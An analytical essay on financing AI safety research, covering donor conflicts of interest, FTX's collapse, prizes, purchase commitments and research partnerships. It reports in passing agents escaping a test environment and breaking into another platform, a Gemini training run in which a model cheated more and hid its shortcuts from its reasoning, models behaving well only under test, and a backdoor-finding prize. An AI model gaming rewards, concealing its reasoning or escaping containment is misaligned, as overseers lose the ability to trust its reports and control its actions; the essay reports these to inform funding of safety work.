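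Charitable grants avoid some of these conflicts, and their recipients can do work that the companies can't credibly do themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which relies on donations, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

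But many of the donors have had a financial interest in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, who set up and funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The four funders connected to these investors account for nearly two-thirds of the money in Manifund's 2026 total. Some of the investors may since have sold or given away their shares.

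Having several donors doesn't necessarily solve this. FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, announced more than $30 million of support in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all connected to that first round.

A donor with Anthropic shares can influence research without interfering. Grantees who hope for another grant may avoid criticising the company or choose projects that its staff would find useful, though there is little direct evidence that this happens. Donors do set limits for other reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because it objected to the recipient's public statements. When one donor supplies more than half of the money, its objections can determine which research happens.

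Some funders have tried to reduce the conflict of interest. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It wants to make AI policy grants without having a financial interest in the companies they affect. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

Such rules will become harder to follow if AI companies' shareholders become the main donors. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, TNW reports. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe made a similar estimate, valuing the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion. Most of the money would probably go to causes other than AI safety.

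TNW warns that the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. If AI shares crashed, donors would have less to give just when struggling companies might be tempted to cut corners.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models new funding for AI safety, narrowly defined, from only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In its main scenario, the money available each year rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as their shares become easier to sell. The field could spend only $0.92 billion well in 2028, because it would have too few researchers and grant assessors.

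On those figures, AI shares could lose half their value and there would still be $3.4 billion a year, nearly four times what the field could use in 2028. Shares would have to fall by about 87% to cause a shortage that year. By 2033, when the field could use the full $6.84 billion, any fall would cause one. These are only scenarios, and they assume that donors give as planned even after large losses. A more immediate danger is that organisations hire people expecting money that never arrives.

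### What happened when FTX collapsed

In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. People left their jobs to start projects with its grants.

In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX and found that much of the money was gone. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, paused most new commitments in related areas while it worked out how to respond. As a result, even organisations with other donors faced more competition for money.

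Some recipients also had to give money back. FTX had used customers' deposits for its own purposes, and its bankruptcy managers tried to recover donations for the people it owed. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received FTX money, agreed to return about $26.8 million. Recipients who had already spent their grants could still have had to repay them.

A fall in AI shares would probably be less damaging than FTX's collapse. FTX's founders had committed fraud, and their fortune almost vanished within days. Anthropic's shareholders own part of a real business, and a charity that received their shares and sold them could normally keep the cash even if the price later fell. But the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders could lose much of their wealth at the same time, because investors who lose confidence in one AI company often sell shares in the others.

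Donors can limit the damage by selling some shares early and paying several years of a grant in advance, so that a crash doesn't stop projects. Recipients can also limit how much they take from any one source, as DNDi does by capping each donor at 25%. That would help only if they counted all donors whose wealth depends on AI shares as a single source.

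## Paying for alignment results with prizes and purchase commitments

Donors to alignment research mostly pay for effort, so they have to guess in advance who will use the money well. They could instead promise to pay for results, but whether that would work depends on how much they can put in writing beforehand. Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder first ask whether it can say what problem it wants people to work on, specify what would count as a solution, and tell which teams are most capable.

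The table shows which kinds of funding make the most use of what a funder knows, according to their framework.

| What the funder knows | Best-suited funding |
|---|---|
| Neither the problem nor who could solve it | Training and shared resources for a whole field, or tax credits for research |
| Who is capable, but not what they should work on | Long-term grants to chosen researchers, or the funder's own laboratories |
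| The problem only | A prize for whichever entrant does best |
| The problem and the capable teams | Research contracts, joint ventures, or a programme whose managers steer several teams |
| The problem and what counts as a solution | A prize for reaching a fixed target, milestone payments, an AMC or another subsidy per unit |
| All three | A purchase contract, a project grant or a loan |

The framework uses AI safety as its example of a problem that a policymaker can name without being able to specify a solution. Under it, a funder who can pick good teams should pay for research contracts or a managed programme, and one who can't could offer a prize to the best entrant. Advance market commitments and fixed-target prizes would not be options. The framework was written partly by members of the Market Shaping Accelerator, who had no obvious motive to play down the uses of pull funding.

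They also say that the answers are matters of degree, and "AI safety" covers many things. Nobody can write a test that a superhuman system would pass only if it were safe. But a donor could specify a program that blocks at least 95% of an AI agent's attempts to delete files without permission and slows the agent by at most 10%. If much of alignment research breaks down into pieces like this, paying for results could be used more widely than the example suggests, provided that solving the pieces achieves what donors want.

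### When the score improves and the model gets worse

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. During training, a model may discover shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

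*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

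A donor who had offered a prize for reducing openly discussed shortcuts would have paid for a 61% improvement and received a model that cheated more and hid it better. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. The run was small and did not produce a model Google sells, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Google could see the problem because it had also examined the solutions. A funder could do something similar by basing payment on a test that developers don't see during training and writing a new test for each round.

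Donors could also ask experts to choose the best work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can make such choices, using 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it.

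Unreliable judges weaken the incentive to do better work. Suppose two teams reach the final, and the judge picks the better one with probability *q*. Doing the better work then raises a team's chance of winning from 1 − *q* to *q*, so with a prize of *P*, the reward for being better is

$$(2q-1)\times P$$

When two teams compete for a $10 million prize, having the better entry raises a team's expected winnings by $5.4 million if the judge is right 77% of the time, but by only $2 million if the judge is right 60% of the time. If five judges were each right 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 92% of the time. But experts in the same field tend to share blind spots, so they can agree and still be wrong. Finished research may be easier to judge than proposals, which would make prizes more workable than these figures suggest.

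Prizes and purchase commitments look more promising for alignment failures that a test can detect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So funders can already specify some alignment problems well enough to compare solutions.

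But the study also weakens the case for offering prizes for those problems. If AI agents can reduce a measurable failure for little more than the cost of computing, a donor can pay for the computing directly instead of offering a prize. Prizes would make more sense for failures that the agents can't fix. The agents' success with small models also doesn't show that the same methods work on frontier models, which may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

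A prize for safety scores could also pay for progress that would have happened anyway. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a company could win just by releasing a more capable model. A funder could try to pay only for the improvement that general ability doesn't predict. If models that gain 20 points on an ability test usually gain 12 on the safety test, a model that gained 20 on the first and 14 on the second would earn credit for two points. But its developer could then earn more by making the model do badly on the ability test.

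### Milestone payments for safer models

Rehse, Valet and Walter of ZEW, a German economic research institute, propose in *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024) that the European Union pay developers for making generative AI safer. The EU would publish a series of milestones and reward the first developer to reach each one. An early milestone might concern how often a model gets its facts right when a user explicitly asks for accuracy.

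Each milestone would combine a safety score with a usefulness score, because a model that never answers would be safe but worthless. Independent testers would measure safety by trying to make the model misbehave. To measure usefulness, the policy brief suggests public contests in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Developers could easily cheat on a simpler test. If the EU rewarded them for models that avoid certain words, for example, they could remove the words and leave the dangerous content.

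Proponents hope that milestones will do for safety what "scaling laws" did for ability. Developers found that models improved fairly predictably with more data and computing power, which persuaded investors to put in billions. A method that made models steadily safer with more spending would make safety easier to finance too. But milestones can reward such a method only if one exists, and nobody knows whether one does. Paying customers also notice factual errors, which already gives developers a reason to fix them, so public money would probably make more difference if it went to fixing other faults.

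To set the size of each reward, the EU would need to know what developers' work costs, and developers would gain by exaggerating. Rehse and colleagues propose a survey with a purchase attached:

1. Developers register for the competition, and only those who register can win.
2. The EU asks a random selection of them for the smallest reward that would make them compete.
3. It also asks how much they would pay for an advanced AI chip.
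4. It offers each developer chips at the price named by another developer whose answer about the reward was similar. Ideally, the developer would have to buy them.

A company that needs €10 million but claims to need €30 million is matched with a company that really needs €30 million. The second company probably needs more computing power and will pay more for chips, so the company that exaggerated has to overpay.

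The penalty deters exaggeration only if it exceeds what the company expects to gain by exaggerating. Suppose the company values a chip at €25,000 but has to pay €40,000, losing €15,000 on each. If its exaggerated answer raises the reward by €1 million and it has a one-in-five chance of winning, it gains €200,000 on average. Exaggerating would then lose it money only if it had to buy at least 14 chips.

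Chips may also be the wrong product. They have a market price, and a company that can buy one elsewhere for €30,000 won't value it at much more than that, however ambitious its plans. The companies' answers would then barely differ, and nothing would discourage them from exaggerating. The policy brief's alternative, access to unpublished data, has no market price and might work better. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that companies might misunderstand the survey or collude. Collusion would be easy if only a few developers had a realistic chance of winning. The auction that economists designed for epidemic vaccines, in which a company's bid doesn't set its own payment, is simpler for companies to understand.

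Arbel's proposals for rewarding safety through sales include a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for businesses and individuals who use AI services with a safety certificate, and priority for the safest companies in government purchasing. The credit would also influence foreign developers who want American customers. But at 10%, it would cost $10 billion a year if customers spent $100 billion on certified services. The certificate would also have to cover properties such as resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. If the certificate's standards were weak, the credit would give companies a reason to oppose stricter ones.

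### Which problems a judge could check

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney sorts research by how easily a judge could tell whether it succeeded. He thinks the best candidate for a prize is verifying how people use AI computing power, because engineers can describe in detail what a useful device would do. He considers policy research a poor candidate, because deciding whether a policy idea is good can be harder than coming up with it.

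AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it is untrustworthy, falls between them. Delaney suggests a contest in which entrants use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers have trained to misbehave. The winner would have to catch a set share of the stronger model's harmful actions using a fixed amount of computing. The contest would be easy to score, but a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that developed bad aims without anyone noticing.

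Solutions to some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in an openly available model and offered $50,000 in prizes for identifying it. The organisers knew the answer, so they didn't need a panel of experts to judge entries. Larger contests could hide subtler faults. But Delaney warns that prizes for a particular technique can go out of date quickly. His example is sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable features, which researchers have turned away from. A fixed prize would have kept some of them working on the technique.

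For alignment itself, Delaney doubts that anyone could write a detailed enough specification. He mentions two alternatives that rely on judgement: yearly awards for the best papers, and a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed that someone had solved alignment. He is not enthusiastic about either, because judging papers takes experts' time and progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single final prize would reward badly.

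A grand prize would also motivate less work than its size suggests. Suppose a team thinks it has a 1% chance of solving alignment within ten years and an even chance of convincing the panel if it does. For investors who want a 15% return, a $1 billion prize is worth only

$$\frac{0.01\times0.5\times\$1\text{ billion}}{1.15^{10}}\approx\$1.2\text{ million}$$

That would pay for a few researchers for a year or two. A team might still compete for the prestige or because it cares about the problem, but then the prize money wouldn't be the reason.

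Writers on AI safety forums are more optimistic about large prizes. Their proposals include a contest worth $100 million or more, a steady supply of bounties between $50,000 and $500,000 for specific findings, and a conference where experts would put a price on each result they want. They often cite the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could reach space twice in two weeks. Teams spent more than $100 million competing for it. This was a good deal for the sponsor, but 25 of the 26 teams won nothing, and some must have duplicated other teams' work.

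The spacecraft prize was also unusually easy to judge. In a later XPRIZE for alternatives to meat and fish, the organisers changed the rules partway through, and some teams dropped out. Several finalists met the written criteria, but the judges awarded no grand prize. A panel deciding whether someone had "solved" alignment would have much more room to withhold the prize. Teams would anticipate this hold-up problem and put in less work.

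A reader commenting on Delaney's essay proposes prizes without specifications. Starting with 2027, juries would judge each year's work once a year for ten years, deciding each time who had done most to make things go well. Covering ten years of work, with ten juries for each year and $10 million per decision, would cost $1 billion. Hindsight would make it harder to win with work that only looked impressive at first. But the average payment would arrive five and a half years after the work. To a team whose backers want a 15% annual return, $10 million then is worth about $4.6 million now, before allowing for the risk that a future jury prefers something else.

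### Secrets and salaries

Teams competing for a prize tend to keep their findings secret, so several may repeat the same failed experiment. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and instructive failures, provided the winners share their findings. Clancy and colleagues also favour rewarding intermediate steps when early findings help the whole field.

AI companies have another reason to keep safety techniques secret. Arbel points out that a company that publishes one pays for its development, while competitors use it for free. If the technique makes the company's products more reliable and so easier to sell, it does better by keeping the technique secret. A prize could require the winner to publish, but it would have to be worth more than the secret. A $20 million prize won't persuade a company to publish a technique it expects to bring in $200 million of extra profit. Arbel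 also suggests patents with compulsory licensing at modest rates, so that the inventor earns something from rivals but can't shut them out. That would only work for techniques that can be patented and whose use outsiders can detect.

Independent teams have less to hide, but many couldn't finance themselves while competing for a prize, and a non-profit has no shares to offer investors. Clancy and colleagues note that academic scientists tend to respond less to commercial rewards than companies do. Delaney suggests restricting some prizes to academics and independent researchers, expecting cash to motivate them more than it motivates staff at frontier companies. Both may be right. A $100,000 award means a lot to a doctoral student and little to an engineer at a frontier company, but neither will found an organisation to win it. Delaney also recommends combining prizes with grants, which would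 let teams without savings take part.

He sees an advantage in prizes for donors whose investments are growing quickly. A donor who keeps $1 million in AI shares instead of granting it now might have $2 million to pay out later. Another reader objected that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. A team that could also double its money in a year would value $1 million now and $2 million then equally. For a team that can't borrow, the early money is worth more. The donor's plan also assumes that AI shares keep rising. Delaney warns that whoever holds the prize money must be very unlikely to go bankrupt, a risk that the Future Fund's grantees faced in 2022 when its backer, FTX, went bankrupt.

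### Britain's order for new AI chips

The British government has already used an advance market commitment (AMC) for AI hardware, though its aim was industrial growth rather than safety. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) set aside £150 million, up from an earlier £100 million, for new kinds of chips that run AI models after training. The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer, and the government plans to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware for that machine later. Young chip companies often get stuck at the prototype stage because they can't find a first customer, so the government offered to be that customer.

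The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* requires hardware that outperforms the current state of the art. It does not specify by how much, on which tasks or with how much electricity. People could therefore disagree about whether a chip qualifies, since it can be faster than its rivals with one AI model and slower with another. The contracts may be more precise.

The UK government had planned to award the money in the summer of 2026. Its *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million on 6 December. The suppliers are Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose processors calculate with light. In July, the science department, DSIT, had told possible hosts for the supercomputer that the new hardware should be running by early 2028 and would use up to 10 megawatts (*Expression of Interest*, 2026).

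This arrangement is closer to a purchase contract than the pneumococcal AMC was. The government will use the chips itself, and it has chosen its suppliers before installing any of their hardware. If another company designs a better chip next year, it can't earn any of the £146.8 million, although it could compete for the later £250 million.

The order may also have changed less than its size suggests. A month earlier, Fractile had raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). If the three companies shared the contracts equally, each would receive about £49 million, less than a tenth of what Fractile had just raised. Still, investors may have been counting on the order, and a working installation could win over other customers. The British state also owns stakes in Fractile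 and OLIX, so it has a financial interest in the success of hardware it must judge.

A government set a useful precedent for safety research by committing money to AI hardware that was not yet on the market. It announced contracts about six months after publishing its plan, whereas the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines took much longer to set up.

### A purchase commitment for a data-centre monitor

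Delaney's main suggestion for an AMC is a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them. He credits the idea of converting data centres in this way to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If governments agreed to pause the training of stronger models, they would need a way to check on one another. The device could let companies keep earning money from existing models during the pause. The design below is hypothetical, including its prices, quantities and probabilities, and nobody has offered such a commitment.

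An ordinary data-centre owner gains nothing by limiting what its own computers can do, so the purchase commitment needs a buyer who wants the limit. In this example the buyer is the British government, which would fit the device to 2,000 racks (cabinets of chips) that it owns or rents for running models, and could then show other governments a working system. The 10 megawatts of new hardware in its supercomputer would power only 100 racks at 100 kilowatts each, so the government would rent the rest from commercial data centres, perhaps through the multi-billion-pound cloud programme in its hardware plan.

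The contract would set out what the device must do:

| Requirement | Hypothetical threshold |
|---|---|
| Detect training | Flags at least 95% of secret test runs |
| Ignore ordinary use | One false alarm per rack every 1,000 days at most |
| Keep the rack fast | Slows it by no more than 3% |
| Resist tampering | Withstands 30 days of attacks by experts with physical access |
| Protect secrets | Reveals neither customers' data nor the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned |

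To show 95% detection with reasonable confidence, the device would have to catch 59 training runs in a row, because a device that detects fewer than 95% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. Across 2,000 racks, the limit on false alarms allows two a day, and inspectors would have to investigate each one.

Training is harder to define. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers, and the developer then adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Producing the answers looks much like serving customers. A monitored data centre could produce the answers and send them to another site, which would adjust the model. So the device could verify only that nobody changes a model inside the monitored racks. The contract would also need rules for large transfers out of the data centre and for new versions of a model coming in.

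The British government would pay £20,000 a device, enough to cover production. Donors such as Coefficient would add a top-up of £80,000 a device from a £160 million fund. Suppose development costs £30 million, each company has an even chance of success, top-ups arrive three years later and investors want a 15% return. A company without rivals would expect £80 million in top-ups, worth about £53 million today. That exceeds the development cost, so the company would go ahead under the investment condition for vaccine AMCs.

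Rivals reduce what each company can expect. The table assumes that companies succeed or fail independently and that the successful ones share sales equally.

| Companies competing | Share of sales a successful company expects | Value of competing, before costs | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | £53m | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | £39m | 75% |
| 3 | 58% | £31m | 88% |
| 4 | 47% | £25m | 94% |

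Three companies would compete, because with a fourth they would all expect to lose money. Donors would expect to pay £140 million in top-ups, but would pay nothing if every company failed. If there turned out to be no reliable way to tell training a model from running one, all three would probably fail, and the real chance of getting a device would be well below 88%.

Companies would also have to believe that the government would buy. If they thought there was a 50% chance that a new minister would cancel the plan, competing would be worth only £26 million to a company without rivals, and none would start. If the government guaranteed to buy 1,000 devices and companies thought there was a 50% chance it would buy the other 1,000, only one company would compete, because with two, both would expect to fall just short of breaking even. Guaranteeing all 2,000 would attract three companies, but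 the government would then have to buy the devices even if they passed every test and proved useless in practice.

A smaller company might not be able to raise £30 million. Donors could pay £10 million after a year to any company whose prototype passed an early test. If the chance of passing were 70%, this would cost donors £7 million on average and be worth about £6 million to the company at the start. Giving the company the same value through larger top-ups would cost donors more than £9 million on average, because the company would have to wait two years longer and might fail in the meantime.

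A company might also design its device to pass the official tests and little else. Donors could hold back a quarter of each top-up for two years and offer a bounty to anyone who trained a model on a monitored rack without setting off the alarm. If someone succeeded, the company would lose the withheld quarter. The delay alone would cut the value of competing by about 6%, enough to deter the third company and reduce the chance of success from 88% to 75%. Donors could raise the top-up to compensate.

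The tester would have to be independent of both the companies and the government. *Scaling Compute*, from ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, describes an ARIA-backed laboratory that builds AI racks around unproven hardware and compares their performance. The UK government's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced another laboratory, for hardware that resists cyberattacks. Either laboratory might have the right skills, but both exist to help young hardware companies succeed, so a separate committee should set the tests and decide who gets paid. An escrow account, or the proposed AMC bank, could hold the money so that a fall in AI shares wouldn't wipe it out.

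A successful device would verify only the racks it was attached to. The British government could prove that nobody was training models on its 2,000 racks, but a company that wanted to train one would use a different data centre. Donors would pay about £140 million to have the device ready in case governments agreed to limit training, and its value would depend mostly on how likely donors thought such an agreement was.

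## A product development partnership for alignment research

In their framework, Clancy and colleagues suggest research contracts or a managed programme for donors who can pick capable teams but can't specify a solution. A product development partnership (PDP) is one kind of managed programme. In a PDP for alignment, donors would pool their money, staff would run a portfolio of projects, and a committee would stop the weak ones. AI companies would lend models and computing power instead of the compound libraries that drug companies provide, and the contracts would let every AI developer use the results.

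Most of these parts already exist somewhere. But a drug PDP can also use a target product profile and a regulator's assessments to judge whether a project is succeeding, and alignment research has neither.

### What would count as a product

An alignment partnership could write a product profile for a narrow tool, such as a filter that stops an AI agent from deleting files, but not for a method that keeps a model honest once the model is more capable than the people checking it.

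Without a profile, the committee has no common target to compare projects with. It also cannot estimate what a success will cost, because alignment research has no agreed stages and no record of past success rates like the one used in the Portfolio-to-Impact model.

A large portfolio may also offer less protection than it seems to if its projects depend on the same idea, a problem HIV vaccine developers had. Suppose a partnership backs 60 projects, each with a 5% chance of solving an important problem. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. But suppose they all rely on the same idea about how models learn, and that idea has a 25% chance of being right. Each project has a 20% chance of success if the idea is right and none if it is wrong. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 25%.

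The closest thing to a product profile for AI is a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a system must and must not do. Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA, pays for tools that would let AI agents write software and prove that it meets such a specification. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) points out that this check would be harder for an AI system to cheat than an ordinary test, because a proof has to cover every case.

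An earlier programme at the American agency DARPA set a good precedent by putting formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by experts. But Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledges that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specification and its assumptions. A proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable gives little assurance if the mathematical model of the grid is wrong. Nobody can yet write "does what people intend" as a specification for a general-purpose model.

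A regulator's role is just as hard to fill. No one decides whether an alignment method works, as the American drug regulator and the World Health Organization did for pretomanid. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists model access and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

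Closing those gaps would only partly help a partnership. A regulator would judge finished models, but the partnership would produce methods, and a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. Someone would have to keep retesting it, as doctors keep checking whether bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic.

### Sixty projects but no second stage

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, already has a donor pool and a portfolio. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

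The selection process resembles a PDP's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor." A panel that included no sponsors then assessed the proposals.

The pooling is looser than in a PDP, because each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. Some of the cash comes from companies whose models the researchers may criticise, whereas drug companies mostly contribute to PDPs in kind. OpenAI, which joined after the institute wrote the guidance, says its grant doesn't influence the choice of projects. A partnership could guard against such influence by giving company donors no say in selection.

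The institute pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones. This is still push funding, but a team can't take the money and then stop working. A university can easily cover its costs while it waits to be paid, but a new non-profit spending £25,000 a month might need £50,000 of its own. The institute pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

The Alignment Project differs most clearly from a PDP in what happens after the grants. A PDP that finds a promising compound has money ready for the next, more expensive trial. The UK AI Security Institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The first projects are at most about a year old, so it is too early to judge their results. If three of the 60 prove excellent and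 need £5 million each to test their ideas on large models, they will have to find new donors. A partnership with the same £27 million could have started 30 projects and kept half the money for the best of them.

### A programme that stopped early

Safeguarded AI has a larger budget (£59 million) and a director who can change its direction. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release such AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions.

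Nearly a third of the budget, £18 million, was for a single non-profit that would train AI models to use the programme's tools. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues he would probably choose none of them. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to learn most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and the money went to the tools instead.

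ARIA's managers stopped this project in a couple of conversations, which suggests that a small group with authority can act faster than a drug partnership's outside committee. But it could cancel a valuable project just as quickly, with no outsider to object.

A future partnership can learn more from why this project was stopped than from how quickly. Drug projects usually end because the drug doesn't work, but this one ended because somebody else was likely to do the job first, at no cost to ARIA. An alignment committee would have to ask at every review whether the next generation of models, or AI agents working as alignment researchers, will make a project unnecessary. Models change every few months, so yearly reviews would be too infrequent. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes its current call for cybersecurity projects, in which teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate group attacks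 what they build.

But the programme has moved away from its original purpose. Ammann, who took over as director, writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. This may be a better use of the money, and the results are easier to check. The change also shows how a partnership without a fixed profile can drift from the problems donors created it to solve towards problems with clear tests.

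So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a group of mathematicians and computer scientists who are to write one "dissertation-length" definition of the languages the programme's tools will use, and lists several of their projects as closed. Another team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is still recruiting teams to build the verified software that would show whether the approach works.

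### Betting on one approach

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, resembles a single drug project more than a product development partnership. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system without memory or goals of its own that would explain the world and act as a check on other models. In the version that the Alignment Project helps fund, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

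Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, apparently in Canadian dollars. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, more than seven times as much (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

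This is far more than the Alignment Project could give any one team, and building a new kind of AI system probably requires that much. But the two governments have put it all into one design, at an organisation that exists to build it. A partnership could have paid for a small version and compared it with rival approaches before committing the rest. The words "up to" may mean the governments can hold back some of the money if early results disappoint. LawZero also plans to sell products based on Scientist AI, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Sales could make it less dependent on donors but could also give it a reason to keep its best methods to itself.

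A focused research organisation is another way to concentrate money on one goal. It is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team, a budget usually in the tens of millions of dollars, and a fixed life of about five years. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has set up several. These organisations build things that are too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company, such as tools for mapping brains. One has maintained Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, since 2023.

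Each organisation has its own leadership and a technical goal that its funders agree at the start, so it needs less central management than a PDP's projects do. This structure would suit building shared tools for alignment research, such as a large collection of AI models with known hidden faults. It would suit open-ended questions less well, because a team with five years to reach a stated goal has little freedom to decide that the goal was wrong. A partnership could use such organisations for projects where it knows what to build.

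### When a gift becomes a dependence

Drug companies lose little by sharing shelved compounds. An AI company's newest model, however, is its most valuable product, and lending it to researchers may expose trade secrets or embarrassing faults. Sharing older models, the nearest equivalent to shelved compounds, would be less risky, but researchers who study them may miss faults that appear only in stronger models.

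Computing power is easier to give. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reported that none of it was under contract and that Nvidia still had to agree on the providers and the commercial terms. Nvidia's cloud partners will supply the computing on Nvidia's chips, and some will go to laboratories at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. A week later, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that Imperial had given no details of which projects would benefit.

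The pledge is worth what researchers would otherwise have paid. If its stated value is based on $4 per chip-hour, but a large buyer could pay $2.50, then $50 million of computing is worth about $31 million. It may still make an experiment possible at a university that couldn't have paid either price.

Once a PDP has a compound and the right to develop it, the project can continue even if the company that donated the compound loses interest. An alignment programme that relies on donated computing power and model access remains dependent on the donor because it needs them continuously. Suppose a programme spends £4 million a year in cash and uses £6 million of donated computing. If the donation ends, the programme has to raise £10 million a year in cash or give up most of its experiments.

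The difficulty of switching suppliers makes this worse. The Nvidia-backed work will use the company's own software for running AI agents, and researchers who build on that software may have to rewrite their code to use another supplier's chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results, because it would lose sales if research persuaded governments to limit the training of large models. It has less reason than a model developer to mind bad news about a particular model, since it doesn't depend on any one model looking safe.

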